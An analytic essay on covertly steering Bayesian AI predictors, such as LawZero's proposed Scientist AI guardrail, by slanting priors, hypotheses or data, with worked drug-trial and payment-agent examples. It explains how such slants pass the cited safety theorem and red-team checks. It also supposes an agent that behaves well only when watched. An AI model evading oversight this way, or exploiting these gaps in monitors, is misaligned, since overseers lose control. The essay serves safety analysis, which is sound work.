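# Covert steering of AI predictions through the choice of priors and hypotheses

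## Bayesian prediction and what covert steering means

Covert steering means choosing a prediction system's starting assumptions or training data to shift certain answers, without telling the people who rely on them and with little loss of accuracy on the data. It is a concern mainly for systems that answer in Bayesian probabilities. Such a system starts with a set of hypotheses about the world and a probability for each, then revises the probabilities as data come in. Someone has to choose the starting probabilities, which matter less and less as the data settle a question but can decide the answer if the data leave it open. Anyone who wants a particular answer therefore has a reason to choose starting probabilities that favor it.

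### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The hypothesis space is the set of hypotheses that a system can consider. The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before taking the data into account. The likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis gives to the observed data. Multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, then rescaling the products so that they add up to one, gives the posterior, which is the probability of each hypothesis after taking the data into account.

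Suppose a company tests a new drug for a lung infection, and there are only three hypotheses about it. The drug may be useless, in which case 40% of patients recover, the same as without it. It may work, in which case 80% recover. Or it may work equally well but also damage the liver some years later. Three patients take the drug, and all three recover.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of three recoveries | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
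|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 0.50 | 0.4³ = 0.064 | 0.0320 | 0.11 |
| Works, no late damage | 0.45 | 0.8³ = 0.512 | 0.2304 | 0.80 |
| Works, late liver damage | 0.05 | 0.8³ = 0.512 | 0.0256 | 0.09 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.2880 | 1 |

Will a fourth patient recover? A Bayesian system doesn't pick the likeliest hypothesis and read off its answer. It averages the answers of all the hypotheses, with the posterior as weights:

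$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{data}) = \sum_h P(\text{answer} \mid h)\, P(h \mid \text{data})$$

Here the average is 0.11 × 0.4 + 0.80 × 0.8 + 0.09 × 0.8, or about 76%. The probability that the drug causes late liver damage is calculated the same way. It does so under only one of the three hypotheses, so the probability is that hypothesis's posterior, 9%.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, favour this averaging on safety grounds. Ordinary training rewards a neural network for fitting the data, and several explanations may fit equally well. Training does not penalise a network for settling on one of them, but if the correct explanation is a different one that predicts harm, the network will be confidently wrong about that harm. An average still includes the prediction of harm, in proportion to the weight of the explanation that makes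 it.

Fit is the probability a system gave to the data that came in. It is usually measured by logarithmic loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a lower loss means a better fit. The three recoveries had a probability of 0.288 (the total in the table), so the loss is 1.24.

The likelihoods follow from the hypotheses, but the priors of 0.45 and 0.05 have to be chosen some other way. One popular rule gives simpler hypotheses higher priors. Each hypothesis is written in some language, and its prior is halved for every extra bit of length, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. The late-damage hypothesis is the "works" hypothesis with a clause about the liver added, and a ratio of 9 to 1 corresponds to a clause of slightly over three bits. The clause's actual length depends on the language, which Bengio and his co-authors leave open.

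The prediction also depends on which hypotheses are included. Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, ranks a missing hypothesis as the most serious kind of error for a safety system, well ahead of slightly wrong probabilities or a few spurious hypotheses. If the company had left late liver damage off its list, the answer would have been zero, however many recoveries were observed.

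### Scientist AI

Scientist AI is a proposed system built around this kind of inference. Its developer is LawZero, a non-profit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, and they will first be used to monitor other companies' AI systems. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's core component, the Predictor, which takes a statement and a context and estimates the posterior probability that the statement is true. A guardrail uses these estimates to block an action proposed by another AI if the probability of harm is too high. It also withholds the Predictor's own answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm (the logarithm of its probability divided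 by the probability of its absence) by more than a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, the guardrail would withhold an answer that raised the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, because the log-odds would rise by about 0.7.

The 2026 paper defends against the danger that the Predictor itself pursues goals. It sets aside the possibility that the prior or the data collection "might themselves be engineered" so that a perfectly faithful Predictor steers people toward harm.

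### What counts as covert steering

A choice of prior, hypothesis space or training data is covert steering if someone makes it to change particular answers, does not disclose it, and loses little fit to the data by making it.

Suppose a competitor wants the predictor to favour the hypothesis that the drug is useless, and raises the prior of that hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.95. The probability of the three recoveries falls from 0.288 to 0.086, and the loss nearly doubles, from 1.24 to 2.45, so the change fails the condition about fit. The effect also fades as more data come in. If 24 of the first 30 patients recover, the data favour "works" over "useless" by about 23,000 to 1, and the probability of "useless" drops below 0.1% despite its high prior. Anyone who wants a lasting effect has to pick a question on which recoveries provide no evidence, such as the one about the liver.

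In honest misspecification, a team chooses a poor prior or overlooks a hypothesis without aiming to steer the predictions. Bengio and colleagues count a predictor as honest as long as its outputs depend only on the prior, the class of models and the data, though they grant that it can still be mistaken. The harm to the user may be the same as from steering. In a less clear case, an engineer picks a prior because it is convenient, notices months later that it makes the employer's product look better, and keeps it for that reason. The engineer had no such aim at first but has one by the time of release, so it seems right to count this as steering from the moment when keeping the prior became a choice.

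A value judgement that is declared openly is not covert. Somebody has to say what counts as harm and how much risk is acceptable, and Bengio and colleagues want humans to make those decisions. A laboratory might go further and announce that its prior favours late damage over no late damage by 9 to 1, because a missed harm is worse than a false alarm. Readers may think this is silly, but they can correct for it. A reader who would have set the odds at 1 to 9 can divide the laboratory's posterior odds by 81 to get her own, which she couldn't do if the laboratory hid its prior.

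Covert steering differs from a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that someone builds into a model to appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase. Covert steering needs no trigger, so everyone who asks about the liver, including auditors, gets the same slanted number. A backdoored predictor also typically departs from its own posterior when the trigger appears, so a more careful calculation from the same prior and data could expose it. The same check could miss covert steering, because a steered predictor may have calculated its posterior correctly.

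An AI system can also acquire goals by itself. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) gives examples of agents that coordinated toward goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. In covert steering, a person specifies the goal, and the system doesn't need goals of its own. Even if LawZero succeeded completely in building a predictor without goals, a person could still skew its prior.

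### Who could do it

The developer's leadership controls more of these choices than anyone else. It can set the prior, the language in which the system writes its hypotheses, the hypothesis space, the definition of harm and the guardrail's thresholds, and it decides what the public sees. It can also present a slanted choice as ordinary policy. Its main handicap is that executives rarely write the code themselves, so other people have to carry out the instruction and may wonder why it was given.

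An insider, such as a single engineer with access to the training code, controls less but may need to control very little. LawZero's design has a preparatory step, contextualization, which sorts every training record into established facts (measurements, computed results, proofs) and reports that some source made a claim. Most text is classified as reports, but Bengio and colleagues allow the designers of this step to classify some scientific statements as facts. An engineer who moves "the drug has no late effects" from the manufacturer's claims to the established facts has determined the answer to the liver question without changing the prior. He has to get the change past his colleagues, though, and a record of it may remain in the code's history for years.

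A data supplier can steer a prediction without falsifying anything, by choosing which records to pass on. For example, a hospital network could share every trial result but withhold the ten-year follow-up, the one study that could have distinguished between the two "works" hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues require that nobody select the data adversarially. They think such selection would be difficult, especially after contextualization, and leave these attacks outside their analysis. The difficulty is plausible for someone trying to bring about an elaborate chain of events, but less so for someone who wants to change one answer and owns the relevant study, because contextualization can label only the records that are supplied.

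The outside author of web text is in the weakest position to steer predictions, because she controls only her own words and can't see the prior. Contextualization also works against her, because the system stores what she writes as something she said. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues give the example of an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. A model trained on contextualized text should learn more about the people who make these claims, without necessarily coming to believe them.

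She does have two small ways to influence the system. Whenever a record reports a claim, the design requires the system to consider the claim's truth as one possible explanation of the report, so publishing a hypothesis at least gets it considered. Bengio also expects theories from the human literature to start with a higher prior than new ones, because the system can describe them briefly by citing them. If a real system works that way, publishing a theory shortens its description and so raises its prior. The size of the increase would depend on the implementation, and publishing many copies need not add to it.

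### Two laboratories

Two laboratories, A and B, train predictors on the same drug trial and publish them. Both predictors have a loss of 1.24 on the trial's three patients, and both give a fourth patient a 76% chance of recovery. A's predictor gives a 9% chance that the drug causes late liver damage, while B's gives 80%. A hospital whose guardrail blocks anything above 20% would let its purchasing software order the drug if it had bought A's predictor, but not if it had bought B's.

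The only difference is that B has swapped two numbers in the prior, 0.45 for late damage and 0.05 for none. More patients won't help distinguish the laboratories, because both hypotheses give the same probability to every recovery. What would show that somebody had steered one of the predictors?

Disagreement between two laboratories about an untested drug wouldn't by itself show that either had steered its prediction, because competent toxicologists could hold either view. Agreement wouldn't rule out steering, since the laboratories might have the same sponsor.

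Waiting to learn the truth is not a much better way to detect covert steering. Suppose the patients' livers begin to fail ten years later. A gave 9% to something that turned out to be true, but about one in eleven of the claims to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 9% should turn out to be true. Perhaps A was unlucky, or had a bad prior in good faith. B looks vindicated, but a competitor of the drug company may have paid for B's prior and been right by accident.

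A motive is evidence of steering, though not very strong evidence. If A's owner also sells the drug, we should be more suspicious of A. But many people with a stake in the answer choose their assumptions honestly, and an owner with a stake in one question also has a stake in many others where nobody tampered with anything.

The most direct evidence about steering concerns how A chose its prior, and whether it would have kept that prior if the answer had come out at 80%. A dated record showing that A fixed its prior by a general rule before anyone had looked at the liver question would count strongly in its favour. A log showing that A tried a dozen priors and kept the only one that brought the answer under 10% would count heavily against it, as would an email from the sales department asking for such an answer. The published predictor contains none of this evidence, so an outsider with unlimited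 access to the model but no access to the laboratory's records could recover the prior perfectly and still not know why A chose it.

Outsiders can check a laboratory's priors against a rule it has declared. Suppose both laboratories say that they prefer shorter hypotheses. B's favoured hypothesis is A's favoured hypothesis plus a clause about the liver, so it should have the lower prior, and B needs to explain why it doesn't. B might reply that most drugs of this class damage the liver, and that its language treats damage as the normal case, so the absence of damage takes extra words. Changing the relative lengths of the two hypotheses by a little over six bits is enough to move the prior ratio from A's 9 to 1 to B's 1 to 9. B may have picked that language because it suits the chemistry or because of its effect on the answer, and outsiders can't tell which from the declared rule.

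## What the Scientist AI safety argument assumes about its prior

LawZero's formal argument for the Predictor's safety mostly assumes that the people who chose the prior had no hidden agenda. The title of its press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), refers to the system's own agenda. If the argument also covered the choice of prior, it would remove much of the worry about laboratories A and B.

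### One correct answer to each question

An AI that only answers questions can still influence the world, because people act on its answers. If training scored several answers to a question as equally good, a system with a goal could pick the one that served its goal, with no visible drop in accuracy. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, which would prevent this with a training objective that has a single optimal solution, so that each question has one correct probability. A system that changed its answer to serve a goal would then score worse. Bengio and colleagues also expect Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power, because it will come closer to the optimum.

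The 2026 paper spells out what the correct probability depends on. Write $P_0$ for the prior and $D_n$ for a dataset of $n$ records. The correct probability of a statement $y$ in a context $x$ is the posterior

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n).$$

Bengio and colleagues point out that the prior, the data and the query together determine this number, provided the prior gives the context and the data a joint probability above zero. They then require a training objective that is zero at $P_n$ and positive everywhere else.

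A given prior, class of models and dataset together determine a single correct answer. For the question about late liver damage, that answer is 9% with A's prior and 80% with B's. The predictors have no freedom when they answer, but the people who wrote the priors had plenty of freedom in choosing them. Extra computing power doesn't remove any slant in a prior, because it brings each predictor closer to the answer that its own laboratory's prior implies.

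### What the argument asks of the prior

The safety argument has four parts. Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. They argue that dangerous predictors are rare among predictors with a similar loss. They forbid any training signal that rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. They also want the prior and the dataset to be "purely epistemic inputs", meaning that nobody should choose them to bring about a particular outcome.

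The formal definition of the prior requires much less than that. The prior must give a probability above zero to every causal model (a program that specifies how each fact about the world arises from other facts and from chance), and it must treat the chance elements as independent. Separately, the class of models must contain at least one correct model. A probability above zero lets a model gain weight if evidence ever favours it, but it doesn't limit how unequal the weights can be. A's and B's priors both satisfy the definition, and so would a prior that gave late liver damage one chance in a trillion.

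In a remark after the definition, Bengio and colleagues say they intend the prior to be broad and epistemically neutral, and they give the example of a prior that favours short descriptions. They add that Bayesian updating is blind to consequences. This is true, but updating has to start from some prior, and it would be just as blind if someone had chosen that prior to serve a commercial interest. Neutrality has to come from how people choose the prior, and the paper offers no test for that.

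The paper offers a formal version of having no stake in the outcome, called consequence-invariance. If two futures share the same past and have the same probability under the prior, swapping them doesn't change an invariant predictor's answers. In the paper's example, a number moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of an upward step equals the probability the predictor announces, within limits of 1/4 and 3/4, so any announcement in that range is self-fulfilling. A predictor with the goal of bringing the number to 10 could announce 3/4 when the number is below 10 and 1/4 when it is above. Invariance rules this out. Because up and down are mirror images, the predictor has to announce exactly 1/2 at zero, and any pull towards 10 has to be matched by an equal pull towards −10.

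The mirror images are equally probable only because the example gives every possible set of announcements the same prior probability. In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues consider a prior that is certain of one particular set instead. If that set brings the number to 10, the posterior predicts those announcements, they come true because they were made, and the predictor counts as consequence-invariant. They conclude that any definition of invariance that the posterior satisfies must depend on the prior. In the main text, they write that the resulting neutrality holds "only up to the evenness of the prior."

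Invariance doesn't help with the liver question, because both laboratories pass the test. The paper's proof that the posterior is consequence-invariant works for any prior. The permitted swaps also leave the causal models in place, so checking invariance never involves comparing the weight on "late damage" with the weight on "no late damage".

### The theorem and its measure of danger

The main theorem deals with a different problem, the risk that training happens to produce a predictor that underestimates harm in just the pattern that lets a disaster through. This could happen because training is partly random and goes through many imperfect predictors on the way to $P_n$.

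To define danger, the designers first specify a harmful event $H$. Let $\gamma_Q$ be a predictor $Q$ behind its guardrail. The excess risk of deploying it is

$$a_H(Q) = \max\{0,\ \operatorname{logit} P_n(H \mid \text{deploy } \gamma_Q) - \operatorname{logit} P_n(H \mid \text{withhold every answer})\},$$

where logit turns a probability into log-odds. The predictor is dangerous if $a_H(Q)$ exceeds a limit, $A_{\text{safe}}$, that the designers choose.

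Theorem 5.26 (by the numbering of the July 2026 version) sorts predictors into narrow bands by their loss, which here means their distance from $P_n$. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a cap on how many times larger training can make that fraction within a band. At every training step $t$,

$$\Pr(\text{the predictor at step } t \text{ is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

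For example, if at most one in a billion predictors in each band is dangerous at the start, and training multiplies that share by at most a thousand, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. The proof only averages over the bands. The hard part is showing that the initial share and the multiplier are small. Neither can be computed directly in practice, so Bengio and colleagues argue for this informally.

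Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because serious harm requires coordination. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio similarly argues that predictors that act like agents fill an exponentially small part of the space of predictors. The 2026 paper gives the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to severely harm 100 users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each user. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is $10^{-20000}$. Bengio and colleagues give this figure only for a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

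With a steered prior, the mistakes would be far from independent. Suppose somebody gives very little prior weight to the hypothesis that months of flattery can damage a healthy user. The posterior may then underestimate the harm of all 10,000 replies, so that one choice has the same effect as 10,000 coordinated errors. The rarity of such predictors doesn't protect against this either, because the steered posterior is the target of the training, which no longer has to produce one by chance.

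The definition of danger wouldn't catch this, because it uses $P_n$ to calculate the probability of harm. Suppose a predictor's guardrail lets it tell a hospital that the fourth patient has a 76% chance of recovery. The hospital orders the drug if it gets this answer, and has a 10% chance of ordering it otherwise. Let $H$ be late liver damage from the drug. Under A's posterior, releasing the answer raises the probability of $H$ from 0.9% to 9%, an increase of 2.4 in log-odds. Under B's posterior, the probability rises from 8% to 80%, an increase of 3.8. If the limit is 3, the answer is dangerous according to B's posterior but safe according to A's, even if the drug does in fact damage livers.

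If someone steers $P_n$, the loss, the bands and the set of dangerous predictors all change with it, and the theorem's bound still holds under the same conditions. It then guarantees that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that is dangerous by the standards of the steered posterior. Bengio and colleagues propose that red-teamers try to falsify the claim about rarity by searching the loss bands for dangerous predictors. The red-teamers would need $P_n$ to decide which predictors are dangerous, so a predictor that shared the posterior's slant would look safe to them.

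Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is relative to the posterior, not to the truth, and that their theorems don't establish whether the posterior identifies the relevant hazards.

### Whether the posterior itself is safe

Even a perfect copy of $P_n$ could be dangerous by its own estimate, so the argument must also assume that $a_H(P_n) \le A_{\text{safe}}$. An honest prior doesn't guarantee this, because the guardrail evaluates one answer at a time. With a threshold of 0.5, it would release ten answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.4. If these effects add up, the total is 4, which would raise the probability of harm from 1% to about 36%. Bengio and colleagues accept that someone has to check or assume this condition for the deployment as a whole.

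The Scientist AI safety argument depends heavily on its prior. An appendix covers the case where computing power grows without limit. In that limit, the predictor converges to $P_n$, and the argument no longer needs dangerous predictors to be rare. The deployed system is then safe as long as $P_n$ with its guardrail is safe.

The check $a_H(P_n)$ would not detect a steered prior, because it also relies on $P_n$ for its estimate of harm. A posterior that underestimates some harm will underestimate it here too, and so will pass more easily than one without this bias. Detecting the bias would require a separate estimate of harm, such as one from a panel of toxicologists or a predictor with a different prior.

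The framework also fails to prevent steering in the opposite direction, but for a different reason. Suppose a competitor of the drug company paid for B's prior, and the drug is in fact harmless. Patients would then go without a drug that works. The framework counts only the risk an answer adds compared with withholding it, so a blocked answer adds no risk by definition. Bengio and colleagues say that situations where abstaining is itself risky need a separate analysis.

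### Two replies about hidden agendas

Bengio and colleagues give reasons to think that no sinister hypothesis will dominate the posterior, but these reasons concern hypotheses that involve an agent or an agenda. A steered prior may just put too much weight on an ordinary hypothesis about a drug, without involving either.

Bengio and colleagues replied in 2025 that the prior will favour honest theories over theories with hidden agendas because the honest ones are shorter. A theory that explains the data and also pursues an agenda has to include a description of the agenda. If that takes ten extra bits, the theory's prior probability falls by a factor of 1,024, and unless the agenda improves the fit, the data never make up for the reduction. Bengio and colleagues also expect limited computing power to penalise theories that need more calculation than explaining the data requires.

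This seems like a good argument against agendas that arise by accident, but it is weaker against somebody who can design the language so that the agenda has a short description. It doesn't work against an ordinary hypothesis such as "The drug works and does no late damage", which contains no agenda and so needs no extra description.

A prior that favors short hypotheses penalizes the late-damage hypothesis for its extra clause about the liver. Suppose that clause takes ten bits. Late damage then gets 1/1,024 of the weight of its rival, and if the two "works" hypotheses still share a prior of 0.50, the posterior probability of late damage after the three recoveries is about 0.09%. This is far below the 20% threshold of the hospital's guardrail, which would never trigger. In a full-scale system the probability should be higher if many similar drugs have damaged livers, because a general rule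 about such drugs could explain enough records to make up for its length. But for a new kind of hazard without such precedents, a sincere preference for short hypotheses could produce the same low probability that the manufacturer would have paid for.

Bengio and colleagues' other reply addresses the possibility that the posterior gives most of its weight to an explanation in which a malicious agent lies behind the data. They respond that people could detect this by asking the Predictor for its explanations. They also think it would make the system more cautious, because a posterior that models a malicious agent correctly gives a high probability to the harms the agent would cause, and the guardrail then withholds more answers.

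Neither point applies to the drug. Critics can dispute the explanation A's predictor generates for giving late damage only a 9% probability, but that explanation won't include why A chose the prior. Extra weight on "no late damage" also makes the system less cautious, because it lowers the estimate of harm and the guardrail then withholds fewer answers.

The 2026 paper does consider overweighted explanations in one place. The rare, coordinated errors that the theorem covers include those that come from giving a malicious-agent explanation more weight than $P_n$ does. But if $P_n$ itself gives an ordinary hypothesis too much weight, a predictor that matches $P_n$ makes no such error. The only part of the argument that would exclude this case is the neutral choice of prior and data, which depends on the people who make it.

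## Questions the data cannot settle

A slanted prior is more than a small problem because more data will correct it on many questions but not all. Laboratories A and B could test their drug on a million patients and still disagree about late liver damage. One line of algebra is enough to show why.

### The prior ratio

The posterior of a hypothesis is its prior times its likelihood, divided by a total that is the same for every hypothesis. The total cancels when we compare two of them:

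$$\frac{P(h_1 \mid D)}{P(h_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid h_1)}{P(D \mid h_2)} \times \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}$$

The posterior ratio of two hypotheses is their likelihood ratio times their prior ratio. Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent if they give the same probability to all the available data. Their likelihood ratio is then 1, so their posterior ratio equals their prior ratio, however much data there is.

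A's predictor began with a 5% chance of late damage, which rose to 9% because the three recoveries counted against "useless". More recoveries would raise it to at most 10%, because the two "works" hypotheses share the probability that "useless" loses, and the one with late damage gets only a tenth of it. B's predictor would rise from 80% to 90% as "useless" lost its remaining probability. The gap between the laboratories would therefore widen from 71 percentage points to 80.

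A question is a data-silent query if hypotheses that fit the data equally well imply different answers to it. The liver question is data-silent, but whether the next patient will recover is not, because the chance of recovery is 80% under both "works" hypotheses.

When the data do bear on a question, the prior matters less as data accumulate. Suppose a sceptic's prior about the recovery rate is equivalent to ten imaginary patients, two of whom recovered, and an enthusiast's is equivalent to ten, eight of whom recovered. With priors of this common type (beta distributions), Bayes' rule adds the real patients to the imaginary ones. The two estimates start at 20% and 80%. They are 65% and 80% after 24 of 30 real patients recover, and differ by 0.2 percentage points after 2,400 of 3,000 do. Enough data also overcome a lopsided prior on two hypotheses, as they did with the competitor's prior for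 "useless". The only priors that no amount of data can overcome are those that give the truth zero probability.

### A guardrail with two hypotheses

Suppose a company wants to let an AI agent run its payments without supervision, and the agent has passed every supervised test. Under one hypothesis, the agent behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching, and the chance of serious harm is 0.1%. Under the other, it behaves well only when someone is watching, and the chance is 20%. Both hypotheses predict the clean record equally well. The guardrail blocks anything with a probability of harm above 1%.

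| Prior ratio (same behaviour : only when watched) | Estimated probability of harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.2 ≈ 0.10 | Block |
| 99 to 1 | 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.2 ≈ 0.003 | Allow |

Further clean tests change neither row. An executive who wants to deploy the agent can have the prior set to 99 to 1, and the guardrail will then approve the agent with no error in its calculation.

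The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose is harder to get past, because it measures the rise in the log-odds of harm compared with doing nothing. Suppose blocking the agent leaves a 0.001 chance of the same harm from other causes. Even with a prior ratio of 99 to 1, approval raises the log-odds by 1.1, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would still block the agent. The executive would need a ratio of a little over 300 to 1. That ratio is more extreme and would be harder to defend if questioned, but the clean record doesn't contradict it either.

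### What a new prior costs in fit

How much fit does somebody lose by changing a prior? Suppose the new prior leaves every hypothesis with at least a fraction $c$ of its old weight. Then, for the whole dataset $D$,

$$P_{\text{new}}(D) = \sum_h P_{\text{new}}(h)\,P(D \mid h) \;\ge\; c \sum_h P_{\text{old}}(h)\,P(D \mid h) = c\,P_{\text{old}}(D).$$

Taking negative logarithms of both sides shows that the total logarithmic loss rises by at most $\log(1/c)$.

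For example, if two hypotheses start with equal weight and one is cut to 1 in 1,000, that hypothesis keeps 1/500 of its old weight. The base-2 logarithm of 500 is about 9, so the change lowers the log probability of the data by at most about 9 bits. The drop approaches 9 bits only if the data overwhelmingly favour the hypothesis that lost weight. If the two hypotheses are observationally equivalent, the probability of the data doesn't change.

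The 9-bit penalty is for the whole dataset, so over a million records it averages about 0.000009 bits per record. This is one reason tests of fit are a poor way to find a tampered prior.

The competitor who raised the prior of "useless" from 0.50 to 0.95 cut the other two hypotheses to a tenth of their old weight. This nearly doubled the loss on three patients, which was originally 1.24, so the change looks clumsy. But it can never add more than 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) to the loss, however many patients there are, and nobody would notice that in a trial with thousands. He still fails in a large trial, but only because the recoveries outweigh his prior.

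The bound applies to exact Bayesian averaging, but a trained network only approximates this and makes its own errors. The bound also gives no guarantee when $c$ is zero. If somebody deletes a hypothesis that the data then favour, the loss can grow without limit.

Economists have an honest use for alternative priors that fit the data equally well. *Estimation Under Ambiguity* studies how to make a good estimate when one only roughly trusts one's prior, and it considers a neighbourhood of priors around a benchmark. When the data can settle the question, this neighbourhood generally contains priors that fit at different levels, and the worst-case answer might come from one that fits terribly. When the data leave the question open, the analysis can keep to priors that give the dataset the same probability as the benchmark does. These are the priors to check a conclusion against, and also the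 ones that a person steering the conclusion would choose from.

### Identified sets

The data often leave a range of possible values for an unknown quantity, rather than a choice between two hypotheses as in the cases so far. The quantity's identified set contains every value that would still be compatible with unlimited data of the available kind.

In *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, Lim (2026) gives the example of a government that has studied a policy in one population and has to decide whether to adopt it in another. The policy's effect is $\phi$ in the studied population and $\theta$ in the target population. The two effects differ by at most a known amount $b$, so $\theta$ lies between $\phi - b$ and $\phi + b$. In Lim's example, $\phi$ is either −2 or 2, and $b$ is 1. A large enough study reveals which value $\phi$ has. If it is 2, then $\theta$ lies between 1 and 3, and no further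 data from the studied population can narrow that range.

Suppose the policy in the example costs enough that it is worth adopting only if its expected effect exceeds 1.9. A planner who spreads her prior evenly over the range from 1 to 3 expects an effect of 2 and adopts the policy. Another planner spreads his prior evenly over the logarithm of the effect, which is also common for positive quantities. He expects 1.82 and rejects the policy. Both could call their priors uninformative, and the study will never show that either is wrong.

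The general argument is short. The probability of the data depends on $\phi$ and not on where $\theta$ lies within its range, so once $\phi$ is fixed, the data leave beliefs about $\theta$ alone:

$$P(\theta \mid \phi, D) = P(\theta \mid \phi)$$

As data accumulate, $\phi$ becomes known, and the posterior for $\theta$ approaches the prior for $\theta$ given that value of $\phi$. The study does change beliefs about $\theta$, narrowing the possible values from −3 to −1 or 1 to 3 down to 1 to 3. But the data never change the relative weights of values within the identified set.

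Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, summed this up as "no Bayesian free lunch". A Bayesian can always analyse a model that the data cannot fully determine, provided the prior covers all the model's unknowns and its probabilities add up to one. But for some quantities, the prior and the posterior are identical. For laboratory A, one such quantity is the chance of late damage given that the drug works, which is 10% both before and after the trial.

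An answer of this kind can also look more precise than it is. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, worked out what the posterior looks like in large samples and showed that a 95% credible set is then smaller than a 95% confidence set. A 95% credible set holds 95% of the posterior probability, while a 95% confidence set comes from a procedure whose sets must contain the true value in at least 95% of repeated samples, whatever that value is. Liao and Simoni (2013), in *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function*, found the same when the analyst doesn't know the form of the likelihood.

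In the policy example with $\phi$ known to be 2, a confidence set has to cover everything from 1 to 3. The planner with the even prior can report a 95% interval of 1.05 to 2.95, while a planner who puts 95% of his prior between 1.0 and 1.2 can report 1.0 to 1.2. The second interval is narrower only because of the prior, though readers usually take a narrow interval as a sign of plentiful evidence.

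The identified set does limit what a steerer can achieve. Liao and Simoni stress that the prior has no effect on the set's boundary, only on which values inside it count as more likely. *Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models*, which studies quantities that the data confine only by inequalities, similarly shows that the posterior outside the identified region falls to zero exponentially fast as data accumulate. Inside the region, it stays above some positive constant (as long as the region has an interior). A dishonest planner with a large study could therefore push the estimate to 1.1 or 2.9 but not to 0.5. If the policy had cost 0.9 instead of 1.9, every planner would have adopted it, and no one would have gained from slanting the prior.

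A steerer can also influence the prediction by making assumptions that shrink the set. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) describes the tension for an honest analyst, who may need strong assumptions to identify a quantity but shouldn't make them without a solid reason. The study can't test whether $b$ is zero, meaning that both populations respond alike, but someone who assumes this gets a single value for $\theta$ with no visible uncertainty.

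Liao and Simoni see the prior's lasting influence as an advantage, because it lets a researcher bring in earlier surveys or practical experience and shows where the conclusion comes from. This seems right if the researcher publishes the prior and readers can understand it. A hospital that receives only a number from a predictor can't tell how much of it came from the data. Liao and Simoni's method also lets the researcher report the identified set alone, which requires no prior on $\theta$.

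Some ties between hypotheses don't matter for the decision at hand. In *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026) study how a central bank should set its path of interest rates, including when the data only narrow the economy's responses to a set of possibilities. Prices, output and interest rates move together, and many accounts of which shocks caused which movements can fit the data equally well. But Kitagawa and Martinalli show that the best path depends only on the part of the model that describes the bank's own policy shocks, so the bank doesn't have to work out the rest. Bengio and colleagues mention an even more harmless tie. Their framework can't distinguish a causal model in which an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds from one in which the reverse is true, but changing the prior ratio of the two wouldn't affect a decision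 about buying potatoes.

### Are important questions about AI data-silent?

Philosophers of science use the term underdetermination for cases where the evidence doesn't settle which of several rival theories is true. A standard example is that, in Newton's physics, no experiment could show whether the universe as a whole is at rest or drifting at a constant speed. Philosophers disagree about how many serious theories have a rival that no possible evidence could rule out, and there may be very few. But covert steering can work even when later evidence would settle the question, as long as the question stays open until the decision is made, for example until a hospital has bought a drug.

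Data often leave hypotheses tied for a time. Lim writes that real data seldom allow precise inferences because data are missing or badly measured, instruments are imperfect, and results may not carry over to new populations. In AI, plenty of questions get new evidence every day, such as whether a model can fix a given kind of software bug. Questions that data cannot settle are more likely to concern how a system behaves without supervision, harms that take years to show, and events that have never happened before. It is hard to say what share of important questions these make up, but people would want a guardrail to answer questions like these.

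Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can observe the intentions, thoughts and beliefs of agents, and that the best one can generally do is infer their probability. Data might still settle a question about intentions, because intentions affect behaviour. Bengio and colleagues also require that the dataset, as it grows, come to reveal everything about the world's causal structure that observable facts could reveal. Even meeting this demanding requirement would not distinguish between two causal models that agree on all observable facts. The requirement also describes a limit that no actual dataset reaches, and Bengio and colleagues note that some events are observable in principle but never get observed.

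Another of their requirements, that every future event follow the same causal mechanism as some past event, does remove many ties. It rules out "the agent behaves well until January and badly afterwards", which would otherwise fit today's records perfectly. But a single mechanism can contain a branch that appears in no record. "Behaves well if watched, badly otherwise" is one mechanism, and supervised tests only reveal its first half.

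Whether tests can distinguish the two hypotheses about the payment agent depends on how well the agent recognises a test. If it recognises 999 tests in 1,000 and misbehaves in the other one, the chance of 10,000 clean tests is about 1 in 22,000, so a clean record that long would practically rule out this version of the hypothesis. When recognition is imperfect, tests can therefore settle the question, but slowly.

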